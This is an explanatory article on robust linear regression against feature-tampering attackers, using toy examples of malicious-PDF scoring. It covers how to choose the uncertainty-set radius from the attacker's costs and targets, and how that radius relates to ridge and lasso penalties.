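# Setting the uncertainty-set size in robust regression from assumed attacker strength

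## Linear regression under attack and the idea of an uncertainty set

Linear regression predicts a number from a list of measurements, which statisticians call features. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. With $d$ features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and coefficients $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_d)$, the prediction is

$$\hat y = x^\top\theta = \theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_d x_d .$$

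Ordinary least squares fits the model to $n$ data points with known true values $y$ by finding the coefficients that minimize the average of the squared errors $(y-\hat y)^2$. Because the errors are squared, one error of 4 counts as much as sixteen errors of 1.

Robust regression is a variant of linear regression for data whose features somebody may tamper with. The defender (whoever fits the model) assumes a set of possible changes, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the coefficients with the smallest error under the worst change in it. The defender also chooses the set's size, called the radius, $\varepsilon$, ideally based on beliefs about what changes cost the attacker, what prediction the attacker wants, and how often attacks happen.

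In *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018) fitted linear models that score PDF files for maliciousness from 0 to 10. They collected 18,658 files, extracted 135 features from each, and took the true scores from an existing analysis tool. These scores averaged 5.56, with a standard deviation of 2.66.

A toy version with two features will do here. Let $x_1$ be the amount of script code in a file and $x_2$ the number of embedded objects, both in standard deviations above the average file, and let the model be $\hat y = 5 + 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. A file with $x = (2, 1)$ gets a 7. If its true score is 8, the squared error is 1. (No attacker can touch the constant 5, so the formulas below leave it out.)

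### The attack

In the setting of Tong and colleagues, the attacker looks at the coefficients after the model is fitted, then changes the features of new files so that malicious ones get lower scores. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this evasion, as opposed to poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data.

For a linear model, letting the attacker see the coefficients (a "white-box" attack) is a fairly mild assumption. Anyone who can submit arbitrary inputs and read the exact scores can solve for every coefficient and the constant after $d+1$ queries, or 136 queries for a model with 135 features.

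A less obvious assumption is that the true score $y$ stays the same when the features change. A malware author who hides the script code has attacked the model, but deleting the malicious script makes the file harmless, so a low score is then correct. The uncertainty set should therefore include only changes that leave the file as dangerous as before.

### The robust objective

In the form that Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, study, the defender solves

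$$\min_\theta \; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\|\Delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \bigl(y_i - (x_i + \Delta_i)^\top \theta\bigr)^2 .$$

For any given coefficients, the defender finds the change $\Delta_i$ to each training input, within the limit $\varepsilon$, that makes the squared error largest. The defender then chooses the coefficients that minimize the average of these worst-case errors. The training files themselves are clean, and the defender changes them only in the calculation, to prepare for attacks on later files. When $\varepsilon = 0$, no changes are allowed and the problem reduces to ordinary least squares.

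The idea of an uncertainty set predates the concern about attackers. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimised the worst-case error for data that are "unknown but bounded". Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, called the set of admissible disturbances the "uncertainty set" and acknowledged that the disturbances might be malicious.

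Xu and colleagues, however, limit the total disturbance to each feature, summed over all $n$ data points, whereas the objective above limits the change to each data point. The per-point limit is the natural choice for an attacker who tampers with one file at a time. In *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) take a middle way, letting the limit vary between inputs as long as the limits together stay within one overall bound. That would suit an attacker who can change a few files heavily by leaving the rest alone.

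### Norms, dual norms and two kinds of error

The double bars in $\|\Delta_i\| \le \varepsilon$ stand for a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one size. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line length. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change, so a radius of 1 lets the attacker move every feature by up to 1 at once. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so with the same radius the changes to all the features can add up to at most 1.

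What matters to the defender is how far the prediction moves. A change $\Delta$ moves it by $\Delta^\top\theta$, and the dual norm of the coefficients is the furthest that a change of size 1 can move it:

$$\|\theta\|_* = \max_{\|\Delta\| \le 1} |\Delta^\top \theta| .$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, while $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are duals of each other. Here is the toy file again, with its prediction of 7 and true score of 8, against a radius of 1 in each norm:

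| Norm of the change | Dual norm of $\theta = (0.6, 0.8)$ | Worst change | New prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 0.8 | $(0, -1)$ | 6.2 | 3.24 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1.0 | $(-0.6, -0.8)$ | 6.0 | 4.00 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1.4 | $(-1, -1)$ | 5.6 | 5.76 |

The pattern holds for every linear model. A change of radius $\varepsilon$ can push the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ in either direction, and the push does most harm in the direction in which the prediction is already wrong. So the worst squared error on an input is

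$$\bigl(|y - \hat y| + \varepsilon \|\theta\|_*\bigr)^2 ,$$

which Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove for the whole family of $\ell_p$ norms. The formula removes the inner maximisation, so nobody has to search for attacks while fitting the model. It also contains the size of the coefficients, which is why robust regression behaves much like regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

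Clean error is the expected squared error on new, unattacked inputs, $\mathbb{E}[(y - x^\top\theta)^2]$. Adversarial error is the expected squared error when every new input has undergone the worst change within a stated radius $\varepsilon$, $\mathbb{E}[(|y - x^\top\theta| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_*)^2]$. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) call these standard risk and adversarial risk in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*.

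Suppose half of all files are like the toy file and the model predicts the other half exactly. Clean error is then $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$. Under $\ell_2$ changes of radius 1, adversarial error is $(4 + 1)/2 = 2.5$, because the attack raises the error even on the exactly predicted files, from 0 to 1. Ribeiro and Schön show that adversarial error always lies between one and two times the sum of clean error and $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$, which is 1.5 here.

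### What "attacker strength" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different things, and only one of them is directly a radius.

The first is how much the attacker can change. Under a hard budget, any change up to $\varepsilon$ is free and anything beyond it is impossible. Under a cost, every change is possible at a price. Tong and colleagues give the attacker a cost coefficient $\lambda$: facing a single model, the attacker picks the new input $x'$ that minimises

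$$(x'^\top\theta - z)^2 + \lambda\|x' - x\|_2^2 ,$$

where $z$ is the prediction the attacker wants. A small $\lambda$ means cheap changes and a strong attacker, who stops where further change costs more than it gains. In the toy example, an attacker with $\lambda = 4$ who wants a score of 2 moves the file a distance of exactly 1, just as if there were a hard budget of 1. If the same attacker wants a score of 0, the distance is 1.4. So a price doesn't fix a radius by itself.

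Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that for tabular data, costs describe an attacker's limits better than the size of the change does. In fraud detection, for example, it is unclear whether raising a transaction from 200 to 2,000 dollars is a "small" change, but one can ask what it costs the fraudster and what it brings in. A fraudster will also spend more to get a more profitable transaction through, so even a budget in dollars would differ from one input to the next. Their models are classifiers, which output a category instead of a number, but the argument applies equally to regression. They also point out that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands an attacker with those costs also withstands one with higher costs. However, a very cautious lower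 bound makes the uncertainty set very large.

For malicious PDF files, Tong and colleagues set the attacker's target $z$ two standard deviations, about 5.3 points, below the true score. The robust objective has no target, and its worst case pushes each prediction further from the true score in whichever direction it already errs. If the toy file's true score were 6 instead of 8, the worst case would push its prediction from 7 *up* to 8, but a malware author wants a lower score. The author's own attack would push the prediction down to 6, making it exactly right. A symmetric uncertainty set therefore includes some attacks that nobody would mount, which is a source of pessimism separate from the radius.

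The attack share $q$ is the probability that an attacker has changed a given input. Expected error is $q$ times the error on attacked inputs plus $1-q$ times the error on clean inputs. With $q = 0.1$ and the earlier errors of 2.5 (attacked) and 0.5 (clean), the expected error is $0.1 \times 2.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. The robust objective in effect sets $q = 1$.

Tong and colleagues combine all of this into the size of a single set, and advise defenders to enlarge it by assuming a small $\lambda$, a large $q$ and an exaggerated $z$. A higher attack share therefore gives a bigger set. This seems a little odd, since attacking more often doesn't let an attacker move any particular file further. The share instead affects how much the defender should sacrifice for protection.

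### Units come before the radius

The meaning of a radius depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose a model adds 0.002 to the score for every kilobyte of file size. If file size is measured in megabytes instead, the coefficient becomes 2. The predictions and clean error stay the same, but a radius of 1 lets the attacker shift the score by 0.002 in the first version and by 2 in the second. Ribeiro and Schön give the general rule that dividing all inputs by some factor and multiplying the coefficients by it has the same effect on adversarial error as multiplying the radius by that factor.

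One of their examples shows that a small $\varepsilon$ per feature can allow a large change in the prediction. The model has $d$ weak features, each a faint and noisy copy of $y$, and gives each the coefficient $1/\sqrt d$. As $d$ grows, clean error falls towards zero as $1/d$. But the $\ell_1$ norm of the coefficients is $\sqrt d$, so adversarial error under $\ell_\infty$ changes grows without limit. At $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, clean error is 0.01 and the attacker can shift the prediction by 1, which is one standard deviation of $y$.

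That looks alarming, but the features in this example shrink as their number grows. At $d = 100$ each has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a radius of 0.1 is already some 70% of a standard deviation, on all hundred features at once. Restate the radius in standard deviations of each feature and the relevant norm becomes $\sqrt 2$ for every $d$. The growth is gone. (Ribeiro and Schön themselves warn that different scalings give quite different results.)

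Dividing each feature by its standard deviation is thus a sensible default. *CaFA* (2025), which studies attacks on neural networks for tabular data, recommends standardised distances because features have different ranges and the same numerical change takes more effort in some features than in others. Still, a standard deviation measures how much ordinary files differ, which may have little to do with what an attacker can change. File size varies enormously, and an attacker can trivially pad a file.

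If the defender knows something about the effort needed to change each feature, it is better to scale each feature by the change that one unit of effort produces. If embedded objects in the toy example were ten times as hard to change as script code, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1 would allow a change of 1 in script code and 0.1 in embedded objects, and the prediction could move by $0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68$ instead of 1.4. Even with this scaling, a norm treats adding script code as exactly as hard as removing it, and it has no natural way to represent the effort of switching between categories. Kireev and colleagues prefer general cost functions partly because such functions can handle both.

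### Too small or too large

Let $\hat\varepsilon$ be the radius the defender assumes and $\varepsilon$ the attacker's actual radius, both in the same units. Setting $\hat\varepsilon$ too small leaves the model with large coefficients that the attacker can exploit, while setting it too large shrinks the coefficients until the model makes little use of informative features.

Javanmard and colleagues derive exact formulas for both errors when the features are independent and normally distributed, and these put numbers on the toy example. Let the true coefficients be $(0.6, 0.8)$, add noise with variance 0.25 to the scores, and compare three models under $\ell_2$ changes:

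| Coefficients | Clean error | Adversarial error, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | Adversarial error, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Adversarial error, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 2.05 |
| Halved, $(0.3, 0.4)$ | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.31 |
| Zero | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Of the three models, the full one is best at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the halved one at 0.5, and the one that gives every file a 5 at 1. No attack can change that last model's predictions, but it is useless for telling files apart. This result is not limited to the example. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that for any training set, all-zero coefficients solve the robust problem once the radius reaches some finite value.

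Both mistakes increase the error substantially. If a defender picks the zero model for fear of an attacker with $\varepsilon = 1$ and no attacker appears, the error is five times the full model's clean error. Keeping the full model against that attacker gives an error of 2.05, which is worse than ignoring the files' contents.

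## How the radius changes the fitted model

The best coefficients shrink gradually as the radius grows, which follows from the formula for the worst squared error on an input, $(|y-\hat y|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*)^2$. Choosing a radius therefore sets how strongly the coefficients shrink, and a defender can choose models between the full, halved and zero ones compared above.

### The worst case for one input

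Let $r = y - x^\top\theta$ be the residual, the true value minus the prediction. If the attacker changes the features by $\Delta$, the prediction shifts by $s = \Delta^\top\theta$ and the residual becomes $r - s$. However many features the attacker changes, the change affects the residual only through the single number $s$.

By the definition of the dual norm, the push is at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ in either direction. Every smaller push is possible too, because the attacker can scale down the strongest change or reverse it. The search over changes to $d$ features therefore becomes a search over one number:

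$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}(r-\Delta^\top\theta)^2 \;=\; \max_{|s|\le\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*}(r-s)^2 .$$

The squared error is a U-shaped function of $s$, so its maximum over an interval lies at one of the ends. The worse end is where $s$ has the opposite sign to $r$. The absolute error there is $|r|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, and squaring it gives the formula. If the model predicts the input exactly, both ends are equally bad. The argument needs only the U shape, so Ribeiro and colleagues extend it to every convex error measure, such as the absolute error.

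*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) also derives the worst-case perturbation. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the attacker moves each feature in proportion to its coefficient. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker moves every feature with a nonzero coefficient by the full $\varepsilon$. Under an $\ell_1$ limit, the attacker can apply the entire perturbation to the feature with the largest coefficient.

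### From a radius to a penalty

Averaging the formula over $n$ data points and multiplying out the square gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2 \;+\; 2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|r_i| \;+\; \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2 .$$

The first term is what ordinary least squares minimizes. The other two put a price on large coefficients, much as two standard methods do. Ridge regression adds $\mu\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the mean squared error, and the lasso adds $\mu\|\theta\|_1$, with a weight $\mu$ that the user picks. (Most papers call this weight $\lambda$, which here stands for the attacker's cost coefficient.)

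The middle term, which multiplies the size of the coefficients by the average absolute error, distinguishes robust regression from ridge and lasso. It penalizes large coefficients more when the model fits badly, so the same radius corresponds to different ridge or lasso penalty weights on different data.

The toy example shows how the conversion works. With the same true coefficients and noise as before, unlimited data and $\ell_2$ changes, the best coefficients are:

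| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Best coefficients | Share of true coefficients kept | Ridge weight $\mu$ with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 100% | 0 |
| 0.2 | (0.55, 0.73) | 91% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | (0.44, 0.58) | 73% | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | (0.27, 0.36) | 45% | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | (0.10, 0.14) | 17% | 4.7 |
| 1.12 or more | (0, 0) | 0% | infinite |

The relation is far from proportional. Doubling the radius from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the ridge weight by almost 13, and going from 0.8 to 1 removes more than half of what was left of the coefficients. A small mistake about the attacker thus matters much more near the top of the range than near the bottom. (At a radius of 1, the coefficients in this table do slightly better than the zero model, with an adversarial error of 1.23 instead of 1.25.)

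Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies how the penalty adapts during training. The model has many normally distributed features and learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients a little after each new data point. Under these conditions, training behaves like ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty whose weight keeps changing. The ratio of the coefficients' length to the model's typical error governs that weight. If the ratio settles, the final coefficients solve a ridge problem with the final weight.

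### Which coefficients shrink

The norm in the attacker's limit decides where the shrinkage falls. Here is the toy example again, at a radius of 0.5 in each norm:

| Norm of the change | What the penalty measures | Best coefficients at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | All zero from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Largest coefficient | (0.57, 0.57) | 1.57 |
| $\ell_2$ | Length of the coefficient vector | (0.44, 0.58) | 1.12 |
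| $\ell_\infty$ | Sum of absolute coefficients | (0.28, 0.48) | 0.90 |

Under $\ell_\infty$ changes, the penalty for each extra unit of coefficient is the same for every feature, so weak features drop out of the model first. In the example, the coefficient on script code reaches zero at a radius of about 0.72, while the coefficient on embedded objects is still 0.2. Statisticians call coefficients sparse when many of them are exactly zero.

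With robustness to $\ell_2$ changes, increasing a coefficient raises the penalty at a rate proportional to the coefficient's current size. Small coefficients therefore add little penalty and rarely reach zero before the others do. Here both coefficients shrink by the same percentage because the features are independent and equally variable, but the percentages would differ if the features were correlated.

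Against $\ell_1$ changes, only the largest coefficient costs anything. The defender cuts it until it meets the next largest and then lowers both together.

If the attacker can change every feature slightly at once, each feature in the model gives them another way to shift the prediction, so only strong predictors are worth including. If the attacker must divide a fixed budget among the features, spreading the weight is safer than relying heavily on any one of them.

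In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022), Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön compared the methods on a standard data set of 442 diabetes patients. The model uses ten features (age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements) to predict how far the disease has progressed a year later. They fitted it at 200 radii, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and plotted how each coefficient changes with the radius.

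The paths for $\ell_\infty$ changes look much like those of the lasso, with coefficients reaching zero one after another. The paths for $\ell_2$ changes resemble those of ridge regression until the radius reaches about 0.32, where all ten coefficients collapse to zero, whereas ridge coefficients approach zero without reaching it. The collapse may look so sudden because the matching ridge weight goes to infinity as the radius approaches a finite value, as in the toy table.

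In their later paper, Ribeiro and colleagues plotted the lasso and $\ell_\infty$ coefficients against the sum of their absolute values instead of the radius, and the two sets of paths were almost indistinguishable. On these data, choosing an $\ell_\infty$ radius is therefore almost the same as choosing a point on the lasso path.

They also prove that the match is exact when the features have mean zero, the true values are positive, and the coefficients are small enough that no prediction exceeds its true value. Every residual is then positive, so the average absolute error equals the average of $y$, whatever the coefficients are. This makes the penalty weight in the middle term constant, and the problem becomes equivalent to lasso or ridge. These conditions are unusual, since a model with a fitted intercept normally errs in both directions. But if the features are distributed symmetrically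 around zero, the match holds approximately in large samples, and the diabetes paths stay close even where the exact conditions fail.

### Limits on the whole data set

So far the attacker has had a separate limit for each input. Much of the older literature instead limits changes to the whole data table $X$, which has one row per data point and one column per feature. The shape of the limit affects both the penalty and what a radius of 1 means.

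The simplest shape is a ball in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes in the table. If $\rho$ is its radius and $r$ is now the list of all $n$ residuals, the largest possible length of the residuals after an attack is

$$\|r\|_2 + \rho\|\theta\|_2 .$$

The attacker reaches this value by changing each input in proportion to its current error, so the worst-predicted inputs get most of the budget. El Ghaoui and Lebret interpret the result as a form of Tikhonov regularization, which includes ridge regression. They see this as a rigorous way to set the penalty weight based on how wrong the data could be.

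For the per-feature limits of Xu and colleagues, with $c_j$ as the largest allowed length of the changes in column $j$, the worst case is

$$\|r\|_2 + \sum_{j=1}^d c_j|\theta_j| .$$

The proof again aligns the changes with the residuals, this time column by column. If every column has the same limit, the resulting problem is the square-root lasso, which replaces the lasso's mean squared error with the length of the residual vector. Unequal limits let the defender penalize easily altered features more heavily.

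The lasso and the square-root lasso produce the same solutions under different weights, so the attacker strength that an existing lasso model protects against can be calculated. If a lasso fit with weight $\mu$ has a root mean squared error of $e$ on its training data, its coefficients protect against changes to every feature with a root mean square of up to $\mu/(2e)$ across the data points. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $e = 0.5$, this limit is 0.2. People who fit a lasso usually choose the weight to cope with noise rather than an attacker, and can lower it as data accumulate. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) points out that lowering the weight this way doesn't work against an attacker with a fixed radius, because more data doesn't make the attacker weaker.

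A defender can also add a Frobenius ball to the per-feature limits, which gives both penalties at once, a version of the elastic net. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) describe this combination in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, but they limit each entry of the table instead of each column. That appears to be a slip, because a later theorem in the paper shows that limits on single entries give no exact penalty when the errors are squared.

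The same holds for any limit per input. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the worst-case length of the residuals then lies somewhere between $\|r\|_2+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ and $\|r\|_2+\sqrt n\,\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, depending on how the errors are spread over the data points. When a robust problem has no exact penalty, it can even happen that no penalty weight gives the same coefficients as any radius. (If the defender minimizes absolute instead of squared errors, the per-input limit does become an exact penalty.)

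The diabetes paths show that limiting the perturbation of each row can produce sparse coefficients if the limit uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Xu and colleagues had written that earlier robust methods, which limited the perturbation of either each row or the whole table, did not produce sparse coefficients.

Stefansson and colleagues join these shapes into one family. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution of the data within a certain Wasserstein distance of the observed one, a distance that measures how much probability has to move and how far. They prove that this is the same as the varying limits described earlier, with a budget $t_i$ for each input and the overall bound

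$$\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon ,$$

where the defender chooses $p$. At $p=\infty$ no budget may exceed $\varepsilon$, which is the per-input limit. At $p=2$ the limit applies to the root mean square of the budgets, and with $\ell_\infty$ changes this is the square-root lasso. Values in between let the attacker concentrate on some inputs, but not without limit. Below $p=2$ the worst-case error is infinite, because moving a tiny share of the probability very far would raise the squared error faster than it used up the budget.

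### Equal radii, different strengths

Suppose 100 files, half with an error of 1 and half predicted exactly, and coefficients of $(0.6, 0.8)$. The mean squared error without an attack is 0.5. With one, it depends heavily on the shape of the limit:

| Limit on | Radius | Worst mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole table (Frobenius) | 1 | 0.65 |
| Whole table (Frobenius) | 10 | 2.91 |
| Each file ($\ell_2$) | 1 | 2.50 |
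| Each feature, over all files | 1 | 0.72 |
| Each feature, over all files | 10 | 4.44 |
| Each file ($\ell_\infty$) | 1 | 3.86 |

A Frobenius radius of 1 has little effect here because 100 files share it. If the attacker splits it evenly, each file moves by only 0.1. Moving every file by $\varepsilon$ requires a shared radius of $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, because the squared changes sum to $n\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 1$, that radius is 10. With the 18,658 PDF files of Tong and colleagues, $\sqrt n$ is about 137, so a shared radius of 1 would allow an even change of only 0.007 per file.

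A shared radius of 10 still allows somewhat stronger attacks than a limit of 1 per file, because the attacker can change some files more than others. The worst such attack moves each of the 50 badly predicted files by 1.41 and leaves the other 50 unchanged.

Once the radii match in this way, the two shapes give much more similar objectives than the factor $\sqrt n$ suggests. Dividing the Frobenius formula by $\sqrt n$ and squaring the result gives the same three terms as the per-input objective, except that the root mean squared error replaces the average absolute error in the middle term. For normally distributed errors, the average absolute error is about 80% of the root mean squared error. Most of the difference between published radii therefore comes from units, and a defender who takes a radius from a paper needs to check which shape it belongs to.

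### Where the radius stops mattering

At the top of the range, all-zero coefficients are the best choice. For the per-input limit, Ribeiro and colleagues show that this happens exactly when

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1} ,$$

where the numerator uses the same norm as the attacker's limit. To see why, start from zero coefficients and take a small step to $\theta$. The better fit lowers the sum of squared errors by about $2(X^\top y)^\top\theta$, which is at most $2\|X^\top y\|\,\|\theta\|_*$. Meanwhile the attacker's push adds about $2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\|y\|_1$. If the addition is at least as large as the best possible gain, no step away from zero helps, and because the objective is convex, no larger move helps either.

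The defender can compute this ceiling before fitting the model. In the toy example it is 1.12 for $\ell_2$ changes. If the model has a constant, the defender should first subtract it from $y$. Tong and colleagues' PDF scores have an average about twice their standard deviation. If those scores were roughly normal, failing to subtract the average would make the computed ceiling less than 40% of its correct value, and the defender would discard the features at radii well below the true ceiling.

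The radius can also stop affecting the fitted model at the bottom of its range, but only when there are more features than data points. Many sets of coefficients then fit the training data exactly. An exact fit has zero residuals, so the robust objective reduces to $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$. The best exact fit is therefore the one with the smallest dual norm, whatever the radius.

The remaining possibility is that some inexact fit does better. Suppose the defender accepts a small error $\eta$ on data point $i$, which allows the dual norm to fall by $\alpha_i\eta$. To first order, the error adds $2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\,\eta/n$ to the objective, and the smaller coefficients save $2\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*\,\alpha_i\eta$. The trade pays only if $\varepsilon > 1/(n\alpha_i)$. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the smallest-norm exact fit is optimal for every positive radius up to

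$$\bar\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n\,\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty} ,$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the list of these savings rates. A standard convex solver finds it by maximizing $\alpha^\top y$ subject to $\|X^\top\alpha\|\le 1$.

The extreme case is a single training file with two features. Take $x=(2,1)$ and a true score of 8, which is 3 above the constant. Any coefficients with $2\theta_1+\theta_2=3$ fit it exactly, and the shortest are $(1.2, 0.6)$. Under $\ell_2$ changes, these are the best coefficients for every radius up to 2.24, and zero is best beyond that. No range of radii gives partly shrunk coefficients, because the exact fit stops being best and zero becomes best at the same radius, the length of $x$. Ridge regression would shrink the coefficients at any positive weight, because a small error adds only its square to the ridge objective, while it adds to the robust objective in direct proportion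 to its size.

With more data there is a gap between the thresholds, but the change to an exact fit is still abrupt. In simulations with 60 data points and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the robust model's training error dropped suddenly to zero as the radius fell to $\bar\varepsilon$, while the errors of lasso and ridge approached zero gradually as their penalty weights fell.

They also give a lower bound on $\bar\varepsilon$ that doesn't require solving the optimization problem. For $\ell_2$ changes, the bound is the smallest singular value of $X$ (the minimum length of a weighted sum of the data points when the squared weights sum to 1) divided by $n$. With 60 data points and 200 independent features of standard deviation 1, this is roughly 0.1. Two defenders who assumed attack radii of 0.01 and 0.1 standard deviations would therefore fit practically the same model.

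Both thresholds depend on the shape of the set. Stefansson and colleagues show that the upper threshold for their family is $\|X^\top y\|/(n^{1/p}\|y\|_{q'})$, with $1/p+1/q'=1$. In the toy example with $\ell_2$ changes, this threshold falls from 1.12 at $p=\infty$ to 0.89 at $p=2$. The lower threshold is the same for every $p$ above 2 and typically higher at $p=2$. When the budget is shared in the root-mean-square sense ($p=2$), the radius therefore affects the model over a narrower range.

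## From an attacker's cost and target to a radius

A defender with beliefs about the attacker's costs and goal can calculate a radius instead of picking one. The algebra is short when there is a single defender and the attacker's cost is proportional to the squared length of the change.

### The attacker's best response

As before, the attacker minimizes $(x'^\top\theta - z)^2 + \lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2$ over the new input $x'$. Tong and colleagues solve this for any number of defenders. With one defender, their solution is

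$$x' = (\lambda I + \theta\theta^\top)^{-1}(\lambda x + z\theta),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix inverse makes this look harder than it is. Write $\hat y'$ for the attacked prediction $x'^\top\theta$. At the minimum the slope is zero, so

$$\lambda(x'-x) = (z-\hat y')\,\theta .$$

The attacker therefore changes each feature in proportion to its coefficient, just as under an $\ell_2$ limit. Multiplying both sides by $\theta$ gives $\lambda(\hat y'-\hat y) = (z-\hat y')\|\theta\|^2$, and solving for the attacked prediction gives

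$$\hat y' = (1-w)\,\hat y + w z, \qquad w = \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\lambda+\|\theta\|^2}.$$

(All norms in this section are $\ell_2$ norms.) The attacked prediction is a weighted average of the clean prediction and the target. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, arrive at the same average. The length of the change is

$$\|x'-x\| = \frac{|z-\hat y|\,\|\theta\|}{\lambda+\|\theta\|^2}.$$

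Suppose a model gives a wine a quality score of 5 out of 10, and the producer wants a 9. The wine is average on every feature, so shrinking the coefficients leaves its clean score at 5.

| Cost coefficient $\lambda$ | $\lVert\theta\rVert$ | Length of change | Attacked prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 5.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 7.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 5.80 |
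| 0.25 | 1 | 3.20 | 8.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 7.00 |

Halving the coefficients always brings the attacked prediction closer to 5, because $w$ decreases as $\|\theta\|$ does. The length of the producer's change can increase or decrease. When the model becomes less sensitive, a producer with $\lambda = 3$ makes a much smaller change, while one with $\lambda = 0.25$ makes a larger change that moves the prediction less.

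### A radius that holds for every model

This creates a circular problem. The defender needs a radius to fit the coefficients, but the attacker's change depends on the coefficients.

One way out is to find the longest change the attacker would make against any model. Since $(\|\theta\|-\sqrt\lambda)^2$ can't be negative, $\lambda+\|\theta\|^2$ is at least $2\sqrt\lambda\,\|\theta\|$. Putting this into the formula for the length gives

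$$\|x'-x\| \;\le\; \frac{|z-\hat y|}{2\sqrt\lambda}.$$

For the wine, the bound is 1.15 at $\lambda = 3$, 2 at $\lambda = 1$ and 4 at $\lambda = 0.25$. The attacker reaches it when $\|\theta\| = \sqrt\lambda$, which makes $w$ one half and leaves the prediction exactly halfway to the target. The attacker makes a smaller change against a less sensitive model, because further changes gain too little to justify them, and against a more sensitive one, because a smaller change is enough to get close to the target.

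The bound is proportional to the gap $|z-\hat y|$ and to the square root of $1/\lambda$. Overestimating the attacker's cost $\lambda$ by a factor of four therefore gives half the correct radius, while misjudging the gap by a factor of four makes the radius wrong by the same factor.

The gap still contains the prediction, so the coefficients haven't vanished completely. If targets and predictions both stay on a scale from 0 to 10, the gap is at most 10 and the radius at most $5/\sqrt\lambda$, whatever the model and whatever the attacker wants. That is a very cautious number. (At $\lambda = 3$ it is 2.9.)

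Even the tighter bound can be too conservative. Take the toy PDF model again, with true coefficients $(0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose that $\lambda = 3$ and every target lies 4 points from the prediction. The bound is 1.15, but robust regression sets both coefficients to zero at any radius of 1.12 or more. A defender who used the bound as the radius would therefore discard both features, and an attacker has no reason to manipulate features that the model doesn't use.

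The defender can instead look for a radius equal to the change the attacker would make against the model fitted with that radius. In this example it is about 0.69, and the best coefficients at that radius keep 57% of their true size. Repeatedly refitting the model with the attacker's latest change as the new radius is a poor way to find it, because the first few radii swing between 1.00, 0.23, 0.94 and 0.34. A better way is to try a grid of radii and see where the attacker's change crosses the radius. The drawback of the smaller radius is that it covers the attacker only against this particular model.

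### Solving the game without a radius

If the defender fully trusts $\lambda$ and $z$, there is no need for a radius at all. They can put the weighted average into the squared error and minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl((1-w)\hat y_i + w z_i - y_i\bigr)^2$$

directly. Game theorists call this kind of problem a Stackelberg game: one player commits first, and the other sees the choice and responds. Because $w$ is a fraction with the coefficients in both parts, the problem isn't convex as it stands, but Wang and colleagues turn it into a convex one with the same solution.

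*Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) goes further and turns it into ordinary least squares on a sphere of radius 1. Here, one of the new variables is $2w-1$, and the others form a vector whose length is the size of the attacker's change divided by the bound above. No part of a point on that sphere can be longer than 1, so the change can't exceed the bound.

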